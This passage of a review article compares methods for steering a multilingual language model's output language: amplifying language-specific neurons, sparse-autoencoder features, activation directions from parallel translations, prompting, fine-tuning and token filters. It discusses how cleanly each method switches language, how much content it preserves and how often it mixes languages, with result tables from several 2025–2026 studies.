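The most direct remedy is to rank neurons by what they do to the output. Saha and colleagues do this for features from sparse autoencoders. They first measure how much more active a feature is on Hindi prompts than on English prompts with the same meaning. They then add a small amount to the feature and record the change in

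(probability of all Hindi tokens) − (probability of all English tokens)

over the first three tokens of the answer. They divide this change by the amount added, take the median over three amounts, and multiply the result by the feature's selectivity. Any negative factor becomes zero.

Suppose one feature has a selectivity of 3 and an effect of 0.01, and another has a selectivity of 1 and an effect of 0.1. Multiplying the two values gives the first feature a combined score of 0.03 and the second a higher score of 0.1. A feature that recognizes Hindi but has little effect on the output scores close to zero. The same calculation would work for neurons, though it requires extra runs of the model for each one. However, three tokens are too few to reveal repetition or a wrong answer. Saha and colleagues therefore propose further controls. They suggest removing a feature to test whether the model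 needs it, forcing it on to test whether it is enough to change the language while preserving the meaning, and using transliterated text to rule out features that respond only to script.

Ranking neurons by effect still requires a comparison with random neurons, because any large disturbance can change a text. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing selected neurons with zeroing random ones, drawn five times with different seeds. Removing random attention and feed-forward units reduced accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, by less than 1%. But when whole hidden-state units were zeroed instead, late layers were sensitive even to random choices, so the random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones.

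The random neurons used as a control should also move by the same amount as the selected ones. A random neuron may have nearly the same activation in every language, so setting it to another language's mean hardly changes it, and the selected neurons then look special only because they moved further. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* corrected for this by displacing random neurons by a matched amount, which produced only about 1% of the effect. The damage to a language was therefore not just the result of a large disturbance. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter to the language, but it comes from removing their usual activity. It does not show whether amplifying them does more harm than an equally large random push. Testing that would show how much of the lost accuracy is related to language.

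The remaining explanations need experiments that change one thing at a time. In each case, the experimenter would have to adjust the strength until both versions produced the target language equally often, and only then compare the quality of the text:

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of u varies | Steer the same neurons at the gate and at the product of gate and u | Less damage at the product |
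| The list includes neurons that only read the language | Steer with the full list and with only the neurons active just before target-language output | Less damage with the shorter list |
| The value is constant | Overwrite with the mean and with a sequence of activations recorded on real text | Less damage with the recorded sequence |
| Neurons are polysemantic | Amplify neurons singly after listing what else each responds to | Errors that match the lists |

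The last comparison takes the most work because a single neuron may have too little effect to measure. Testing small groups of neurons that share a second role, such as French neurons that also respond to numbers, would make it easier. If amplifying that group produced more wrong numbers than amplifying other French neurons, the result would be more specific evidence of polysemanticity than general damage is.

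## Do learned features, directions or other controls steer more cleanly?

Besides amplifying language-specific neurons, an experimenter can change learned features, add a direction to the whole internal state, choose neurons by their effect on the output, or use a prompt or further training. A cleaner control would switch the language at least as often as amplifying language-specific neurons does, keep the text in that language and preserve its content. Researchers who study the alternatives nearly always measure how often the language switches and sometimes whether the content is preserved, but hardly ever whether the text mixes languages.

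### From neurons to features

The usual argument for features is that neurons are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that describes a model's internal state as a sum of a few features, each meant to stand for one thing. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The SAE first computes an activation for every feature:

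f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the internal state at one token. The SAE then rebuilds the state from the activations:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most activations at zero, either by penalizing their size or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer of Llama 3.2 1B, of which at most 32 are active on any token.

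An SAE is structured like a very wide feed-forward layer, but its weights are trained differently. A neuron's weights are trained to predict text, while an SAE feature's weights are trained to help reconstruct the model's internal state from a few features at a time. Neither kind of training targets languages, so researchers still have to search for the features that go with French, and they can choose the wrong ones.

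Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the state. Suppose the SAE represents the state at an English token as 4 × food + 2 × plural, with the French feature at 0. Raising the French feature to 5 adds five times its direction and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Raising a feature pushes the state the same way along its direction at every token, whereas raising a neuron's gate can push it either way, depending on the sign of the factor u. But feature directions overlap, and later layers respond to the whole state, so steering with a feature that represents one concept can still have several effects.

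### How specific the features are

Deng and colleagues score a feature for a language by its mean activation on that language minus its average over the other languages. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a mean activation of 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean, 2.0 on Thai and less than 0.6 on each of the other six languages. Its score for Chinese is about 15.4. Unlike LAPE, this score depends on how far apart the activations are.

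To test whether the model needs these features, they removed each language's top two from the internal state:

x′ = x − d̂ d̂ᵀ x

where d̂ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The average negative log-probability per token rose much more on text in that language than on text in other languages. The formula subtracts everything that lies along the direction, including whatever overlapping features contribute, so some of the damage may come from those other features.

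The features did not fully separate related languages. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. Removing the French features considerably worsened predictions of Spanish text in some layers, but hardly affected predictions of Japanese text. In some layers, removing both French features damaged French more than the two separate removals combined, perhaps because each feature can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

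Another test suggests these features respond to more than spelling. Deng and colleagues ended Spanish sentences with a French or Korean noun. The Spanish feature was more active on that noun, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active, than when the noun stood alone. A feature's activity therefore depends partly on the language of the surrounding text, which is useful for steering because a model tends to continue in that language.

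*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* applied the entropy score to features instead of neurons, using 15 languages. A feature counted as language-specific if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in one language, and its activation probability in every other language was less than half its highest. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle to late layers. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language. Much as with amplified neurons, activating them could shift text generated without a prompt toward that language, but it also affected perplexity in other languages while barely changing it in that one.

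Some of these features also seem to represent something narrower than a language. From examples of text that activated them, a language model described one English feature in the last layer as responding to conversational fragments with filler words, and another as responding to numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing. If these descriptions are right, activating the features would change the style of the output as well as its language. But the descriptions are only moderately reliable. A second model used them to predict whether a feature would be active on new text, with a median accuracy of about 75%, where guessing gives 50%.

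### Changing a single feature

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to steer Gemma 2 9B's output language by changing a single feature in one layer. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and looked for the features whose activations differed most between the two. They then added the difference in activation to one feature while the model continued 500 English prompts. For comparison, they gave the instruction-tuned version the same prompts, preceded by "Please generate in" and the name of the language.

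They measured content with LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, even across languages. The score is the similarity between the prompt and the output, and an output in the wrong language gets zero. Averages over all outputs therefore mix language with content. Dividing them by the share of outputs in the right language removes the zeros, as in the last two columns:

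| Target language | Right language, steered | Right language, prompted | Similarity, steered | Similarity, prompted | Similarity without zeros, steered | Similarity without zeros, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

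Steering switched the language more often than prompting did in all four cases. For Chinese, it also seems to preserve more meaning, but only because the prompted model so often used the wrong language. When the prompted model used the right language, its output was much closer in meaning to the prompt than the steered output was. This doesn't prove the prompted answers were better, since a model that merely translated the prompt would also score high.

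Another weakness of the comparison is that the steered model was a base model and the prompted one was not. Chou and colleagues also report the best of several features and layers, which they apparently chose using the same 500 prompts, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

The printed samples show familiar side effects. Given "A just society should provide", the model continues with "for la educación" when steered toward Spanish and "for la justice sociale doit assurer" when steered toward French. Both continuations begin with a leftover English word, as "Time管理" did under neuron steering, and the second is not grammatical in English or French. The Spanish text also contains "accesibles y accesibles" ("accessible and accessible"). The longer passages are mostly fluent, however, and many samples switch cleanly at the first word. The test itself requires a kind of code-switching,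 because the model has to finish an English sentence in another language.

Steering worked best in layers 29 to 36 of 42. At layer 29, Chou and colleagues traced much of each language feature's activation to a single attention head, one of the parallel units in the attention component. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. If the head does cause the activation, part of the language signal comes from attention. LAPE steering acts only on feed-forward neurons, so it couldn't change that part directly.

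### Directions from parallel translations

An experimenter can also skip the features and work with the internal state directly. The method is to average the states over a set of texts in each language and subtract one average from the other:

v = average state on target-language texts − average state on source-language texts

Translations are useful here because they have the same content. Suppose the state is the sum of a language part, J for Japanese or F for French, and a content part. With one sentence about cats and one about trains, the Japanese average is J + (cats + trains)/2 and the French average is F + (cats + trains)/2. Subtracting the French average from the Japanese one cancels the content and leaves J − F. In practice, anything else that differs consistently between the two sets, such as punctuation, also stays in the vector. Gurgurov and colleagues applied a similar subtraction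 to selected neurons only, where it worked slightly less well than adding the mean.

Deng and colleagues compared the usual method, which adds such a vector at every token, with their own, which adds it only at tokens where the source language's top two SAE features are active. If a French text should continue in Japanese, their method largely stops steering once the model is writing Japanese and resumes if it slips back into French. The neuron experiments in which steering turned correct answers into wrong-language ones suggested a similar remedy.

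They asked three models to continue a text in another language. They applied the ordinary vector in one layer, because it worked worse in several, and the feature-gated vector in three. The table averages their results over nine languages. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token on texts in other languages, so a lower value means less collateral damage:

| Model | Success, every token | Success, feature-gated | Loss, every token | Loss, feature-gated |
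|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9% | 88.5% | 4.92 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 88.1% | 4.28 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 89.7% | 3.93 | 3.29 |

Gating raised the success rate in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and language and lowered the loss in 25. But success sometimes fell by more than 10 percentage points, as it did for Chinese in Gemma 2 2B (from 84.7% to 71.9%) and for Thai in Llama 3.1 (from 88.4% to 78.0%).

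The loss improves substantially, which for Llama 3.1 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 51 to 27. But the results don't include the unsteered model's loss, so we can't tell how much damage remains. Some is likely, because features that are also active on related languages would open the gate on the wrong texts. The loss also doesn't measure whether the continuation made sense or stayed in one language.

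Another of their tests shows a risk of steering the whole state. They added the vectors while asking a model to identify a text's language, and counted a wrong answer as a success. Both methods could push the model toward that mistake. For someone who wants a French question answered in Japanese, this would be a side effect, since the model should still be able to identify the question as French.

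### Selecting features by their effect

A feature's activation doesn't show how a change will affect the output, and neither does a difference between averages. *Neural FOXP2* (Saha and colleagues) therefore ranks features by multiplying their selectivity by their measured effect on the first few tokens, so a feature must score well on both to rank high. It then combines the selected features with directions.

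For each sentence pair, Saha and colleagues subtract the English feature activations from the Hindi or Spanish ones. If three pairs give differences of (4, 2), (2, 1) and (6, 3) on two features, the single direction (2, 1) fully describes the change of language. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, finds such shared directions when there are many features and the match is only approximate. They keep the strongest directions from a run of adjacent layers where different samples of sentences give nearly the same directions. While the model runs, they push the selected features along these directions and subtract a component typical of English. They choose the largest strength that keeps task scores and next-token probabilities within set limits.

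The main results are for Llama 3 8B. The language columns give the average score from an automatic language identifier. Leakage is the rise in Spanish when the target is Hindi:

| Intervention | Hindi | Spanish | Leakage | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt naming the language | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Random features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
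| Selected features without the directions | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Directions applied to all features | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Full method, outside the chosen layers | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Full method | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

In the table, restricting the directions to selected features raises the Hindi score from 0.56 to 0.81 and cuts leakage from 0.18 to 0.03. The full method also does better than the prompt on every measure. According to the abstract, performance improves in translation, question answering, inference and summarization, but the combined task score fell by 0.01. The table therefore supports the claim that the method preserves task quality, but not that it improves it.

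The table doesn't show whether the method beats neuron steering. Its caption lists a reproduction of LAPE steering as a baseline, but the table has no row for it. An appendix describes how to compare the two methods fairly, with the same layers, limits and number of edited units, and predicts that LAPE might leak more or reduce task quality more. The table also has no row for neurons chosen by their effect, so it can't separate the benefit of using features from the benefit of measuring effects.

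Even the printed numbers seem provisional. Saha and colleagues write that their method "is expected to" achieve the main result, and their section on reproducibility still contains unfilled placeholders, such as an instruction to state which internal state the method changes. They also exclude mixed-language and transliterated output from the evaluation. They list outputs that start in the target language and soon switch away as one case in which their score rises but human judges disagree, so a high score doesn't mean that the text stays in Hindi.

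The method also replaces the internal state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, so anything the SAE fails to capture is lost, whether or not the output language changes. Chou and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original state and adding only the change to it. Saha and colleagues list poor reconstruction as one possible cause of gibberish. Another is steering too strongly, which they associate with repeated words and broken scripts. Steering with features can evidently fail in much the same ways as steering with neurons.

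The two studies also differ on where to intervene. Saha and colleagues restricted their search to low and middle layers, but Chou and colleagues found almost no effect in early layers and the best results in late ones. They used different models and SAEs, and Saha and colleagues measured only the beginning of the output, so both results could hold in their own settings.

### Better-chosen neurons

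Nie's experiment on language confusion suggests that raw neurons can work well if they are selected well. Zeroing just 100 neurons per language, chosen by their effect on the first wrong-language token, worked nearly as well as multilingual tuning for most languages.

Those neurons are presumably as polysemantic as any others, so polysemanticity alone can't explain why amplifying LAPE neurons doesn't steer cleanly. Nie, like Saha and colleagues, selected units by measuring their effect on the output, and both changed far fewer units than a typical list of language-specific neurons contains. Either the selection method or the smaller number of units might matter more than the choice between neurons and features.

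The result doesn't carry over directly to amplification. Nie was keeping a model in a language it was already supposed to use, which is easier than switching an English answer to Japanese. He also lowered activations instead of raising them. His selection method needs a tuned model for comparison, and a developer who has one could use it instead, unless the tuning had made the model worse in other ways.

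### How far the results can be compared

It would be a mistake to rank these methods by their success rates. The tests differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Study | Model | Task | Check for mixed languages | Check of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, base | Continue an English prompt in another language | One label per output | Similarity to the prompt |
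| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Continue a text in another language | One label per output | None for the continuation |
| Saha and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Begin in Hindi or Spanish without being told to | Mixed output excluded | Combined task score |
| Nie | Llama 3 8B | Answer in the expected language | Label for every line | Not comparable with the others |

*CLaS-Bench* allows a fairer comparison because it tests several methods on the same models and questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote Danish far more reliably with another steering method than with neuron steering, so its weaker Danish results under neuron steering came from the intervention itself. A result for one language doesn't show that the other method is better in general.

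### Prompts, training and token filters

The obvious alternative to these methods is to name the language in the prompt. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In *CLaS-Bench*, an instruction did slightly better than neuron steering in Aya Expanse but much worse in Llama 3.1. The low prompting scores in the feature studies may likewise reflect the particular model and wording more than prompting in general. Prompting also doesn't require editing the activations, and in translation, naming the language usually gave better results than amplifying its neurons.

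Fine-tuning can make the right language the default, as it did for Command R, but the result depends on the languages in the training examples. Tuning centred on English had the opposite effect on Llama 2 70B. Even a suitable tuned model may occasionally mix scripts, as the fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B in *SASFT* did.

Fine-tuning can also add ability, whereas steering only makes better use of what the model has already learned. Saha and colleagues recommend prompting where instructions are reliable, their own method where the model knows a language but doesn't choose it by default, and fine-tuning where the model lacks competence. Feature steering also needs an SAE for each layer to be changed, and experimenters have to train any that nobody has published for the model. SAEs trained mainly on English, such as those for Gemma 2, may represent small languages poorly.

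To remove stray words in the wrong language, a developer could filter the candidate tokens instead of changing the model's internal state. *Language Confusion Gate* often found a token in the right language among the top candidates, so the filter would rarely lack a replacement. It could easily exclude Chinese characters from an English answer, but would have more trouble keeping Spanish out of a Portuguese one, because the two languages share an alphabet and many tokens. It would also have to allow names and borrowed words that belong in the text.
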